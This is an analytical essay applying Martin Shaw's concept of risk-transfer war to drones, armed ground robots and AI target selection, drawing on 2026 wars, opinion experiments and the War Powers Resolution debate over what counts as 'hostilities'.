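# Risk transfer in war when AI and uncrewed weapons take one side's losses

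## What risk transfer in war means

Risk transfer in war means fighting in a way that, compared with a stated alternative, lowers the danger to one's own forces and thereby raises it for someone else. For example, an air force protects its crews by bombing from above the reach of anti-aircraft guns. If its bombs then miss more often than they would from lower down, people on the ground bear part of the danger the crews escaped. The sociologist Martin Shaw used the term in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) for the wars that Western states fought between 1991 and 2003. He published a book on the same theme, *The New Western Way of War*, in 2005.

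Shaw was writing mostly about crewed aircraft. Armies can now send machines with nobody on board, and software can draw up target lists faster than a staff of officers can. These changes sharpen his question of whether the danger disappears or shifts to other people when one side loses machines instead of soldiers.

### The people and the machines

War can harm people in five positions. A government usually counts its own soldiers first. "Own-side casualties" are deaths and injuries among the armed forces of the party whose decision is under discussion, so a dead Russian infantryman is an own-side casualty for Moscow and an enemy one for Kyiv. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but that does not settle how many of them it is right to kill. Shaw asks whether a side that runs almost no risk may practise "industrial killing on a hapless enemy". The label "enemy civilians" is imprecise. The people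 of Raqqa in Syria were living under Islamic State rule when an American-led coalition bombed the city in 2017 to drive the group out, and it is odd to call them the coalition's enemies. Local allies are militias, rebels or weaker national armies that want the same outcome as an outside power and do much of its fighting. Third parties are states or populations that take no part in the fighting but suffer from it. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in November 2026 Iran was still striking the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

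Three technologies, often grouped in headlines as "AI weapons", are changing the danger these people face. Two involve uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles, aircraft, boats or munitions with no one on board.

A person at a distance steers a remotely piloted system, such as the large American MQ-9 drone, and decides when it fires. In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, MQ-9s made up 45 of the 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, according to DeCamp (2026), *Report Details 81 US Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War*. Ukraine also relies on ground robots, which had completed more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, according to Bidochko (2026), *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. They passed 25,000 missions in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000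 Missions a Month*. Few of these missions are combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations, and 2 percent are fighting.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Reports of such weapons need careful reading because "AI" also refers to many other things. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, describes a mission in which software did the driving, but finding a way past craters is a different task from choosing whom to shoot. In July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat landed a robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of the Black Sea coast, and the robot's machine gun had an AI-assisted targeting system. Bidochko describes the gun mount as remotely operated, so on that description a person still controlled the firing. Jungherr, Schlude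 and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, do count autonomous drones among the important features of the war in Ukraine. They also usefully sort systems by whether they take a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision they move from people to machines. By these criteria, the self-driving robot is highly automated but has little direct part in lethal force.

AI target selection is the reverse case. It is highly lethal but only partly automated, because software proposes or ranks targets and people approve them. American forces used the Maven Smart System, built on software from the company Palantir, in the opening attack on Iran. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, O'Connor reports, and on the first day they struck a girls' elementary school in Minab. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026),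 drawing on *The Washington Post*, attributes part of this pace to AI. By September more than 100,000 people were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

Unlike the other two technologies, AI target selection does not directly take anyone out of danger. A remotely piloted aircraft has no pilot on board, but the aircraft that bombs a target chosen with software may well have a crew. The software can protect that crew indirectly, for instance by helping to destroy air defences sooner. It directly affects how many places an air force strikes in a day and how long anyone spends checking each one.

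### Operators who are still in danger

Drone operators in Ukraine are hunted by the enemy, although the phrase "riskless war" suggests people in an office far from any fighting. Russia's Rubicon unit, the core of its uncrewed forces, specialises in cutting supply lines and hunting Ukrainian drone teams on the ground. The "kill zone", the belt in which drones make movement deadly, now extends up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Dowling, in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*. Rubicon's own people are at risk much further back. On 7 November 2026 Ukrainian drones struck one of its bases in the occupied city of Berdyansk, 107 kilometres behind the front. Hyatt (2026), in *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*, quotes the Ukrainian command as saying that Rubicon lost specialists who trained other operators.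 This is one side's claim about the other's losses, but it is consistent with Russia's withdrawal of Rubicon units from northern Donetsk in September after heavy losses.

American forces in the Iran war were much nearer the safe end, though Iran still damaged some of their aircraft on the ground at American bases. The benefit of having no crew aboard is clearest when an aircraft comes down. By May, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, had recorded the loss of four F-15E fighters, each with a crew of two. Friendly fire brought down three of them over Kuwait, and all six airmen ejected safely. The fourth came down over Iran, and American forces needed separate search-and-rescue operations to recover its two airmen. When an MQ-9 drone is lost, there is no crew to rescue, and what remains is the financial cost. The Congressional Research Service's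 *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* cites an estimate of between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion for all equipment losses up to 1 August.

Bidochko makes the same point about ground robots with a rescue that looks absurd in purely financial terms. A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him never reached him, but the seventh covered 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. If soldiers had gone instead, each failed attempt would probably have left more people to rescue. A man quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* calls the robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

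The danger to an attacker's own forces varies. A Ukrainian drone team is safer than infantry in a trench but much less safe than an MQ-9 crew. NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo is at the safest extreme and is the limiting case of Shaw's theory.

### Shaw's account of risk-transfer war

Shaw argues that since Vietnam, the main political risk of going to war has been the sight of death on television, and that a government can escape most of that risk by keeping its own soldiers alive. Western states therefore rebuilt their way of fighting around aircraft, long-range artillery and guided bombs. In his view, they had largely abandoned the mass bombing of cities, and the new way of war had a different structure, with five elements.

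1. *Killing the enemy.* Western firepower falls mainly on enemy armed forces. Shaw counts this as a transfer too, back from civilians to soldiers, against the twentieth century's drift towards wars in which most of the dead were civilians.
2. *Local allies take the risks on the ground.* Special forces do most of what ground combat Western troops still do. Partners do as much of the rest as possible: the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan, the Kurdish militias in Iraq.
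3. *Small "accidental" massacres.* Nobody intends them and planners try to avoid them, but planners also know that some will happen. Most kill a handful of people and some kill 50 to 100. The worst, at the Amirya shelter in Baghdad in 1991, killed around 400.
4. *Media management.* Governments try to keep pictures of victims and large totals of the dead out of circulation, because visible killing would cost them support.
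5. *Indirect civilian casualties.* Hunger, disease and wrecked water supplies also kill, and blame for those deaths is hard to fix on anyone. Governments tolerate them more easily for that reason.

Shaw's moral argument rests mostly on the small massacres, which he calls a "completely predictable consequence of the protection provided to Western military personnel". Attacking from height and at a distance keeps the attackers safe but also produces targeting errors. A commander who accepts the protection also accepts the errors, and Shaw concludes that the transfer of risk to civilians is deliberate even though no single death is.

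He supports the account with a table of estimated deaths in four wars. The question marks are his own.

| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Local allies' soldiers | Enemy soldiers | Civilians killed directly by the West | Civilian deaths from indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | hundreds? | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | hundreds? | 1,000 | 500 | few? |
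| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | few? | thousands or tens of thousands? | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | few? | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | thousands |

In every war, the West directly killed at least ten times as many civilians as it lost of its own people. No ratio can be calculated for Kosovo because enemy action killed none of NATO's people, though a few died in accidents. NATO committed no ground troops until Serbia had conceded, and its aircraft flew mostly at heights where little could reach them. It killed about 500 civilians. In the first three months in Afghanistan, the Taliban killed one American, a CIA officer, while American bombs killed between 1,000 and 1,300 civilians, according to an estimate by the defence analyst Carl Conetta that Shaw regards as conservative.

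Some columns of Shaw's table rest on much better evidence than others. He took the Western dead from official lists of names, but gives only orders of magnitude for everyone else and calls the numbers for local allies guesses. Counting indirect deaths also requires a judgement about cause. Conetta estimated that between 8,000 and 18,000 Afghans died over four months of hunger, exposure, illness or injuries suffered while fleeing, and attributed at least 40 percent of those deaths to the war and the crisis around it. Shaw admits that such a percentage is arbitrary. The largest civilian toll in the table, from the ruin of Iraq's infrastructure in 1991, is in the column where the evidence is weakest. This is awkward for his theory, although its fifth element predicts it.

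A more serious limit of the table is that it gives only the distribution of deaths, and a lopsided distribution doesn't show that risk was transferred. To show that, we would need to know how many civilians would have died had the attackers fought some other way, which the table doesn't include. Shaw acknowledges that these wars directly killed far fewer civilians than the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Compared with those earlier wars, the new way of war had lowered the danger to both soldiers and civilians.

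### Allies and proxies

Shaw's claim about local allies has the weakest support in his table, which lists "hundreds?" for two wars and "few?" for the other two. Later wars support it better. In what scholars came to call remote warfare, as E-International Relations' *Remote Warfare* defines it, local partners do most of the front-line fighting and a state supports them with air strikes, special forces, training, contractors and intelligence. France, Britain and Qatar sent special forces to train and assist the Libyan rebels in 2011. Iraqi forces fought the Islamic State group street by street in Mosul, and the Syrian Democratic Forces did the same in Raqqa, while the coalition mostly supplied artillery and air strikes from behind.

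When a state passes the danger of fighting to an ally, civilians often end up bearing some of it. A partner force may lack the training, equipment or will to protect them, and may call for an air strike where a better-equipped army would have cleared a building. With few of its own people on the ground, the outside power struggles to check targets beforehand or count the dead afterwards. Such checks had helped to cut civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The outside power also loses some control over whom it helps. In 2015 the Dutch parliament agreed to non-lethal aid for moderate Syrian groups that respected the law of war. Three years later the newspaper *Trouw* found that more than 22 militias had received trucks, laptops and uniforms worth 25 million euros, and that the foreign ministry knew some of them were abusing human rights. *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, by the conflict researchers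 Demmers and Gould in E-International Relations, presents the case as an example of governments escaping scrutiny by fighting through others.

An ally's death does not by itself show that the ally died in a Western soldier's place. The Kosovo Liberation Army was fighting Serbia for its own reasons. Whether NATO's air campaign raised or lowered the risk to the KLA's fighters depends on the alternative. The campaign probably left them more exposed than a NATO ground invasion would have, but less exposed than if they had fought on alone.

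### Compared with what?

That is why the definition of risk transfer includes a stated alternative. Danger here means expected harm, judged when the commander decides, so an operation that kills nobody through luck may still have been very dangerous. Let *s* be the expected deaths among one's own soldiers and *c* the expected deaths in some other group. Choosing method A over method B transfers risk if *s* is lower under A and the same change raises *c* for at least one other group. The word "thereby" in the definition refers to this causal link. If more civilians die under A because of an intelligence error that would also have happened under B, the soldiers' safety did not cause those deaths.

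Risk reduction means lowering the danger to one's own forces without raising it for anyone else. Much of what Ukraine's ground robots do seems to fit this definition. In one Ukrainian regiment, robots now handle up to 90 percent of deliveries, and using a robot instead of a soldier to carry water and batteries to a trench puts no one else in more danger.

People often confuse risk transfer with a third possibility, a war that nobody would otherwise have fought. If a government attacks only because its machines let it do so with little risk to its own soldiers, it has created the danger to the civilians who die rather than transferred it to them.

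A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how these differ. An army wants to take a town. It can send infantry from house to house, bomb the defenders out, or send armed ground robots. The example assumes that each method succeeds and kills the same number of enemy soldiers, and that no allies or third countries are involved.

| Option (invented figures) | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
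|---|---|---|
| House-to-house assault | 20 | 10 |
| Bombing | 0 | 60 |
| Ground robots | 0 | 10 |
| Not fighting | 0 | 0 |

Choosing bombing over the assault is pure risk transfer, because it saves 20 soldiers but kills 50 more civilians, or 2.5 for each soldier saved. Choosing robots over the assault is risk reduction, because the soldiers live and the civilian toll stays at ten.

Replacing bombing with robots saves 50 civilians, but it fits neither definition because the army was losing nobody to begin with. An army that already has command of the air therefore cannot justify the robots as force protection, meaning measures that keep its own soldiers from harm. It would have to choose them for legal or moral reasons, or to capture a town intact.

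The ranking changes again when each option is compared with not fighting. Robots then add ten civilian deaths and bombing adds sixty. The assault adds the deaths of ten civilians and twenty soldiers, but the prospect of losing those soldiers is the only thing in the table that might have kept the army from going to war.

The robots save 20 soldiers, save 50 civilians or kill 10 civilians, depending on what the government would have done without them. They save 50 civilians each time they replace a bombing and kill 10 in each attack that happens only because they are available. On these figures, they lower the civilian death toll as long as they bring about fewer than five new attacks for each bombing they replace. The break-even point would change with other figures, and if robots killed as many civilians as bombs do, no number of replaced bombings would make up for a single new attack. People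 who disagree about military robots are often disagreeing, without saying so, about how many new attacks the robots bring about for each bombing they replace.

Each side tends to pick the alternative that suits it. An army that buys robots compares them with an infantry assault, while a critic compares them with peace. Shaw argues that bombing endangers civilians more than the alternatives would, but he combines two comparisons by including both military and non-military alternatives. NATO created the risk that killed civilians in Kosovo if the alternative was non-military, but transferred it if the alternative was another way of fighting that would have killed fewer civilians. A ground invasion in 1999 might have killed more.

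People can also die when a state stays out of a war. Shaw lists some 12,000 Albanians killed by the enemy in the events that led to the Kosovo war. When an opponent is already killing civilians, the main question is whether an air campaign stops the killing, speeds it up or leaves it unchanged. Ukraine's position is different. It increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) describes in *'We don't have infantry'*, and the quotation in her title points to one reason. An army with no infantry to spare must use a robot or leave the trench empty.

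The alternative can reasonably be either what the government would have done or what it ought to have done. The first is a question of evidence, and often a hard one. The second depends on how much danger soldiers have a duty to civilians to accept, which moral philosophers disagree about. Writers who switch between these questions end up blaming an army for not carrying out an assault it would never have ordered, or excusing it because the only alternative it considered was worse.

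### Will autonomous weapons continue the pattern?

Several writers expect drones and autonomous weapons to continue the pattern of risk transfer that Shaw described. An essay published by the German civil-rights association Humanistische Union applies his concept to America's drone campaigns. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* places autonomous weapons, along with private military contractors, among the "risk transfer paths" that appeal to rich states averse to casualties.

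A state that buys a weapon to keep its own soldiers out of danger has no comparable reason to spend money on the safety of the people it attacks. Autonomy also does not make a weapon precise. It concerns who or what decides to launch the weapon, not where the warhead lands, so a missile that flies exactly where software sent it will still destroy a school that the software had listed as a barracks. The gains in accuracy that made the wars Shaw describes less deadly than Vietnam therefore do not automatically carry over to autonomous weapons. The size of the explosion also matters, whether a person or software decides to launch. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes that, for some purposes, definitions should single out weapons with kinetic or explosive effects, because they put civilians in immediate danger, especially in towns.

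The reply is that a machine can replace a bomb as well as a soldier. In Shaw's account, civilians die because attackers keep their distance to avoid being killed. With nobody on board, the attackers no longer need that distance. A robot can go up to the door, and it can wait or let the other side shoot first, since the attackers risk losing only the robot. It can also fire a rifle-calibre round where an aircraft would have dropped a bomb. This is the third row of the invented table, and if it describes real machines, force protection no longer conflicts with the protection of civilians.

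Another defence of autonomous weapons, set out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that they lack the fear, anger and battlefield stress that lead soldiers to commit war crimes. The same work also warns that the human cost of war is a political barrier to starting one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that robots might make wars less bad if they reduce war crimes, and cites Simpson and Müller (2016) for the view that the real issue may be how risk is distributed. That seems the better question, because a weapon without anger can still shift risk onto others, for example by attacking only from high altitude.

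*Crimes of Dispassion* objects that defences like this one rest on an idealised picture of how autonomous weapons would operate in war, and warns that the weapons would make killing more routine and its victims less human in the eyes of those who authorise it. This does not refute the reply, which is about what machines make possible, but it does bear on whether armies will use them that way, and the evidence on AI target selection is not encouraging. A robot that waits patiently at the door needs time, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the window in which operators can review targets is "exceedingly small". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces tried out early versions of it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments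 on reducing civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it, "so they don't get them".

Combat robots also have to work before they can replace bombs. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers against Russian lines, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the next 28 might get through, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Until robots get through reliably, a commander whose robots have failed still has to choose between sending infantry and bombing.

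## Whether governments use force more readily when machines take the losses

In insurance, moral hazard means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. A driver whose policy pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. Critics of remote warfare think that uncrewed weapons affect governments in a similar way. They argue that a leader who would hesitate to send soldiers will send machines, and the people under attack will suffer for it. In the invented example of the town, this is the army that would have stayed at home without its robots and whose attack kills ten civilians.

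The argument has four steps:

1. Deaths among a country's own soldiers lower public support for a war.
2. Leaders know this, and it makes them use less force than they otherwise would.
3. Uncrewed systems prevent those deaths.
4. Leaders who have uncrewed systems therefore use force more often, or for longer.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain why drones fit this argument better than earlier long-range weapons did. Commanders once had to choose between protecting their own people and hitting the right target. Artillery crews sit further from the enemy than mortar crews, for example, but their fire is less selective. A drone offers both safety and accuracy, because it can circle over a suspected target for hours while its pilot sits thousands of miles away. Drones also need fewer bases near the fighting and fewer allies, who might ask for something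 in return. And because accurate strikes kill fewer bystanders, a government faces less public outrage. Walsh and Schulzke contrast drones with nuclear weapons, which many scholars credit with preventing wars by making them ruinous. By the same logic, a weapon that reduces what a country loses by fighting should make war more common, since it shrinks the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war.

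Reducing one side's losses in war creates a moral hazard only if other people still bear the harm. Ukraine's supply robots do not create one, because they shift no harm to anyone else. The concern applies to attacks that harm people who cannot vote in the attacker's elections.

### How far deaths lower support

In the early 1970s the American political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support fell by roughly 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold. On this pattern, a war with 60 percent support at 1,000 casualties would have 45 percent at 10,000 and 30 percent at 100,000. Each additional casualty therefore reduces support most when the total is small. If the pattern holds generally, a weapon that keeps losses in the hundreds protects a government when opinion is most sensitive to each loss.

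Total casualties can only rise as a war goes on, and so can its length, the money spent and the number of broken promises about victory, so it is hard to tell which of these explains Mueller's pattern. The pattern also rests on only two wars, both of them large and reliant on conscripts.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied American opinion during the Iraq war of the 2000s and found that people's tolerance for casualties depends on whether they think the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they think it will succeed. Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, doubts that most people weigh wars this way and argues that they largely follow politicians they trust. Someone who backs a war out of loyalty to a president will probably also tell a pollster that it is going well, so it is hard to tell whether expecting success causes support.

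Mueller's finding makes drones a powerful political tool, because they remove the casualties that erode support. If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, drones help less, because a campaign that loses no soldiers but achieves nothing should still lose support, though more slowly. Drone campaigns against militants are especially prone to this problem because, as Walsh and Schulzke observe, they offer few set-piece battles to win, and the public has difficulty seeing any success. But voters who see neither casualties nor victories may stop thinking about the war, and a government can tolerate that inattention for a long time.

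### What leaders do about it

Leaders sometimes act as if they fear casualties. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that American forces would leave Somalia. When the genocide in Rwanda began the following April, militias and soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the United States stayed out. These cases support the drone critics' claim that fear of casualties restrains leaders, but the restraint in Rwanda was a disaster, and a weapon that weakened it might have done some good there. The moral hazard argument also depends on the assumption that most of the wars leaders avoid for fear of casualties are ones they ought to avoid.

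Leaders weigh more than the risk of casualties among their own forces. In 2011 President Obama could have bombed Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan or tried to kill him with a drone. He sent commandos in helicopters instead, at considerable risk to them, partly because a raid could confirm who was inside and would do less harm to the neighbours. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who study how presidents choose between drones and crewed aircraft, argue that the choice depends on a president's own attitude to risk. That seems right, because a drone removes only the risk to the crew. The strike may still fail, kill the wrong people or anger another government, and presidents may rank those dangers differently.

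Germany had a long public argument about this point before it armed its drones. Soldiers told a hearing organised by the Christian Democrats that, with unarmed drones, they could watch attacks on their camps but not defend their comrades. The plea for better protection won wide support in parliament. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then one of the leaders of the Social Democrats, warned that the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing with a joystick was very thin. He did not deny that armed drones would protect Germans, but he feared what else a government might do with them afterwards.

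The war against Iran shows how much danger to his own troops a president may accept. President Trump began it with no prospect of avoiding American losses entirely. The American campaign relied heavily on drones and AI target selection, which reduced those losses, but it also used crewed aircraft and bases within Iran's reach. By the middle of May 2026 the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to Now Georgia's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war*.

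### Paratroopers or drones

Political scientists have turned to experiments because historical cases cannot show what the public would have thought of the same war fought with a different weapon. They usually give randomly assigned groups of people news stories that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' support for the attack.

Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of such experiments on Americans through the polling firm YouGov. In one scenario, al Qaeda members have tried to bomb an airliner, and an intelligence service has located the group's training camps in Yemen. Some respondents read that paratroopers will attack the camps, and others that drones will fire missiles at no risk to American personnel. Americans preferred the drones, a preference Walsh and Schulzke attribute to concern for soldiers' lives. They describe the effects of drones across their experiments as important but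 nuanced.

This scenario changes two things, because respondents who read about drones also read an explicit reminder about safety. Other researchers separated the two in four surveys with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, conducted in 2022 and published in 2025. They rewrote the story for each country and added a version that mentioned the drones without the reminder. Respondents rated the plan from 1 (definitely do not attack) to 7 (definitely attack). They also rated how likely their own soldiers were to die, again from 1 to 7.

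| What respondents read | Average support for the attack | Average expected likelihood of own-side deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers will attack | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones will attack | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones will attack and none of our personnel will be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Drones raised support by about a quarter of a point. This is a small effect, equal to 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.14 with the reminder about soldiers' safety. Most of it came from Poland and one of two Italian samples, and the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. People thought deaths were less likely after reading the reminder, but it barely changed their support.

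The researchers suggest that casualty aversion may have less influence in Europe than in the United States, with its memory of Vietnam, but their results may have a simpler explanation. Between the paratrooper story and the plain drone story, expected deaths fell by about 1.1 points and support rose by 0.23. If support kept rising at that rate as expected deaths fell, the reminder should have added about 0.11, but it added 0.06. With around 1,100 people in each group, the margin of error on such a comparison is nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the result fits both no effect and the expected one. The safer interpretation is that European opinion responds weakly to the danger facing soldiers, whether people infer that danger from the type of weapon or are reminded of it.

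Reminders about the victims had a larger effect. Compared with the version that promised safety for soldiers, support fell by 0.27 standard deviations when the story added that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and by 0.23 when it added that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. Sarah Kreps had found in 2014 that such reminders also lowered support among Americans. In Europe, a sentence about the dangers to other people lowered support about twice as much as switching from paratroopers to drones changed it. A government that relies on public support for drone strikes has more to gain from keeping civilian deaths out of the news than from advertising the safety of its pilots, as Shaw would have predicted.

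Jared McDonald and James Igoe Walsh raised a deeper problem in 2020, which also applies to Walsh's earlier experiments. People who read about a weapon also infer what kind of war it is used in. A story about paratroopers suggests a large operation with a firmly committed government. A story about drones suggests a small, perhaps secret operation against an enemy who cannot shoot back. If the drone story wins more support, some respondents may be supporting the smaller war they have imagined, so the experiment has not isolated the effect of danger to soldiers.

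The European survey contains a hint of such guesswork. Respondents who had just read that none of their country's personnel would be at risk were asked how likely the attack was to kill some of those personnel. Their average answer was 3.46, between "somewhat unlikely" and "neither likely nor unlikely". They may have expected terrorists to retaliate or troops to follow the drones. They may also have skimmed the story, which the researchers could not rule out because they did not test whether people had absorbed it. Either way, they were judging a somewhat different war from the one described.

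### AI in combat

Research on autonomous weapons has a similar difficulty. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61 percent of respondents supported autonomous weapons that protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Only 41 percent supported them when the description made them offensive and no more effective. Because the more popular weapon was both safer for soldiers and more effective, the 20-point gap does not show how much each feature mattered. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, the promise of success may explain much of it. Support also rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

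Autonomy might also weaken the restraint on leaders by reducing blame for civilian deaths. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how decisions were divided between a system and its human operator. This had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. But the more autonomous the system, the less people blamed the military operator when a mistake killed civilians. The public might instead blame the commander or minister who chose the weapon. If it does not, autonomy would reduce the political damage from civilian deaths as well as from soldiers' deaths, and the moral hazard would be worse than in the classic argument.

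Jungherr and colleagues carried out the broadest recent survey, with 9,000 people in nine countries including China, Germany and the United States. In January 2026, a month before the attack on Iran, they asked how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the defence system least appropriate, but its average rating was still at least 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, everywhere except Britain, where it was 3.89.

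The belief that AI benefits society generally was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point of that belief went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with attitudes to the six uses overall, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, perhaps because they expected rivals to have AI too.

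None of the survey's six questions mentioned whose lives the systems would save, so it doesn't show whether safer soldiers make the public more willing to fight. It does weaken a common hope that public revulsion at "killer robots" will restrain governments even if casualties no longer do. The revulsion is limited to one use, and a government can avoid most of it by keeping a person somewhere in the process. Even that may be unnecessary in Japan, where respondents to a 2024 survey reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* showed no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

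### From opinion to the decision to strike

Whether governments use more force is a separate question from what the public will accept, and counting strikes is not enough to answer it. Since 2002 the United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes on militants, most of them in the tribal areas of Pakistan and others in Yemen, Somalia, Iraq and Syria. Without drones, it would have bombed some of these targets from crewed aircraft, tried to arrest others, and left the rest alone. In Iraq and Syria crewed aircraft were already bombing the same enemy, so drones probably added little. But it is hard to imagine Pakistan's government putting up with years of raids by American paratroopers, so the campaign there probably could not have happened without drones.

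Governments could kill at a distance without risking their own forces before they had armed drones. In 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies, Clinton fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda targets in Sudan and Afghanistan without putting any American in danger. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the attacks did not last long enough to undermine the group. Drones may therefore have changed how long campaigns last more than whether governments start them, because a government can keep drones overhead for years without spending much money or attention.

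The strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific look like a simple case of machines making violence easier. They began on 2 September 2025, and by 2 November American forces had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, mostly with drones. The Coast Guard's established practice was to stop such boats, board them and arrest the crews, which puts the boarding party in some danger and normally kills nobody. Compared with boarding, the strikes transfer risk from American sailors to the people on the boats, who may or may not be smugglers.

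Yet drones may not have caused the campaign. A jet or a warship could have sunk the same boats with almost as little danger to its crew, since a speedboat is no threat to either. There is also no sign that the administration had wanted to strike earlier but held back for fear of losing aircrew. The absence of danger to Americans did matter in the administration's legal defence of the strikes.

### A sixty-day limit on "hostilities"

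Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, in the last stages of the Vietnam War. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without Congress's approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end the hostilities within 60 days of that report unless Congress has declared war or authorised them, although the law allows another 30 days to withdraw troops safely.

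Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* describes two early attempts to say what the word covers. In 1973 the House Foreign Affairs Committee explained that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was "somewhat broader in scope" and included confrontations where nobody had yet fired. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower definition, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. Because an exchange of fire needs two sides, shooting at people who cannot shoot back is arguably not hostilities under that definition, and the argument gets stronger as the killing becomes more one-sided.

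In 2011, President Obama's administration came close to arguing that military operations are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution if they put no American troops at risk. When the air campaign in Libya reached its sixtieth day, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally binds the executive branch, thought that the resolution's sixty-day limit applied. The administration overrode that advice. Its lawyers argued that American forces had only a supporting role in a NATO mission, that they faced little danger, that escalation was unlikely, and that the means were modest, mostly attacks on air defences and a few strikes by Predator drones. Two of these arguments relied on the absence of ground troops. Many in Congress disagreed. With votes from both parties, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operations, expressly including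 the drone strikes, were hostilities.

In the autumn of 2025 President Trump's administration needed a similar argument for the boat strikes. It had reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the 60-day limit expired on 3 November. Shortly before that date the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An anonymous senior official told *The Washington Post* that the War Powers Resolution had always been about "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", and that drones launched from distant ships did not do that. Obama's lawyers had relied on four considerations, including a supporting role under a United Nations resolution, while the official's argument rested almost entirely on distance from the target.

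The argument has some basis. The law refers to introducing American forces into hostilities, and Congress passed it just after some 58,000 Americans had died in Vietnam, so it could be read as a law about sending soldiers into danger.

The statutory case against that reading is still strong. The committee's explanation of the word counts against it, and so does the timing. While Congress was writing the law, it was also trying to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, and Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main architects, said the executive's arrogance over that bombing had helped the law pass. It would be strange if the same Congress had meant to exempt attacks from the air. The administration also contradicted itself when it justified killing the crews by claiming to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, then denied that the conflict involved hostilities, although Congress had chosen "hostilities"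 as the wider term.

Opponents also point to presidents' own conduct. Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026) cites reports to Congress on strikes that put few or no Americans in danger: Clinton's cruise missiles in 1998, Obama's strikes on Houthi sites in Yemen in 2016 and Trump's on Syria in 2017 and 2018. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each attack was over within days, so reporting it did not constrain the president, and presidents usually word their reports to avoid conceding that the resolution's 60-day limit has begun to run. Congress also passed resolutions in 2019 and 2020 that treated the refuelling of Saudi-led aircraft and the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities, but Trump vetoed both.

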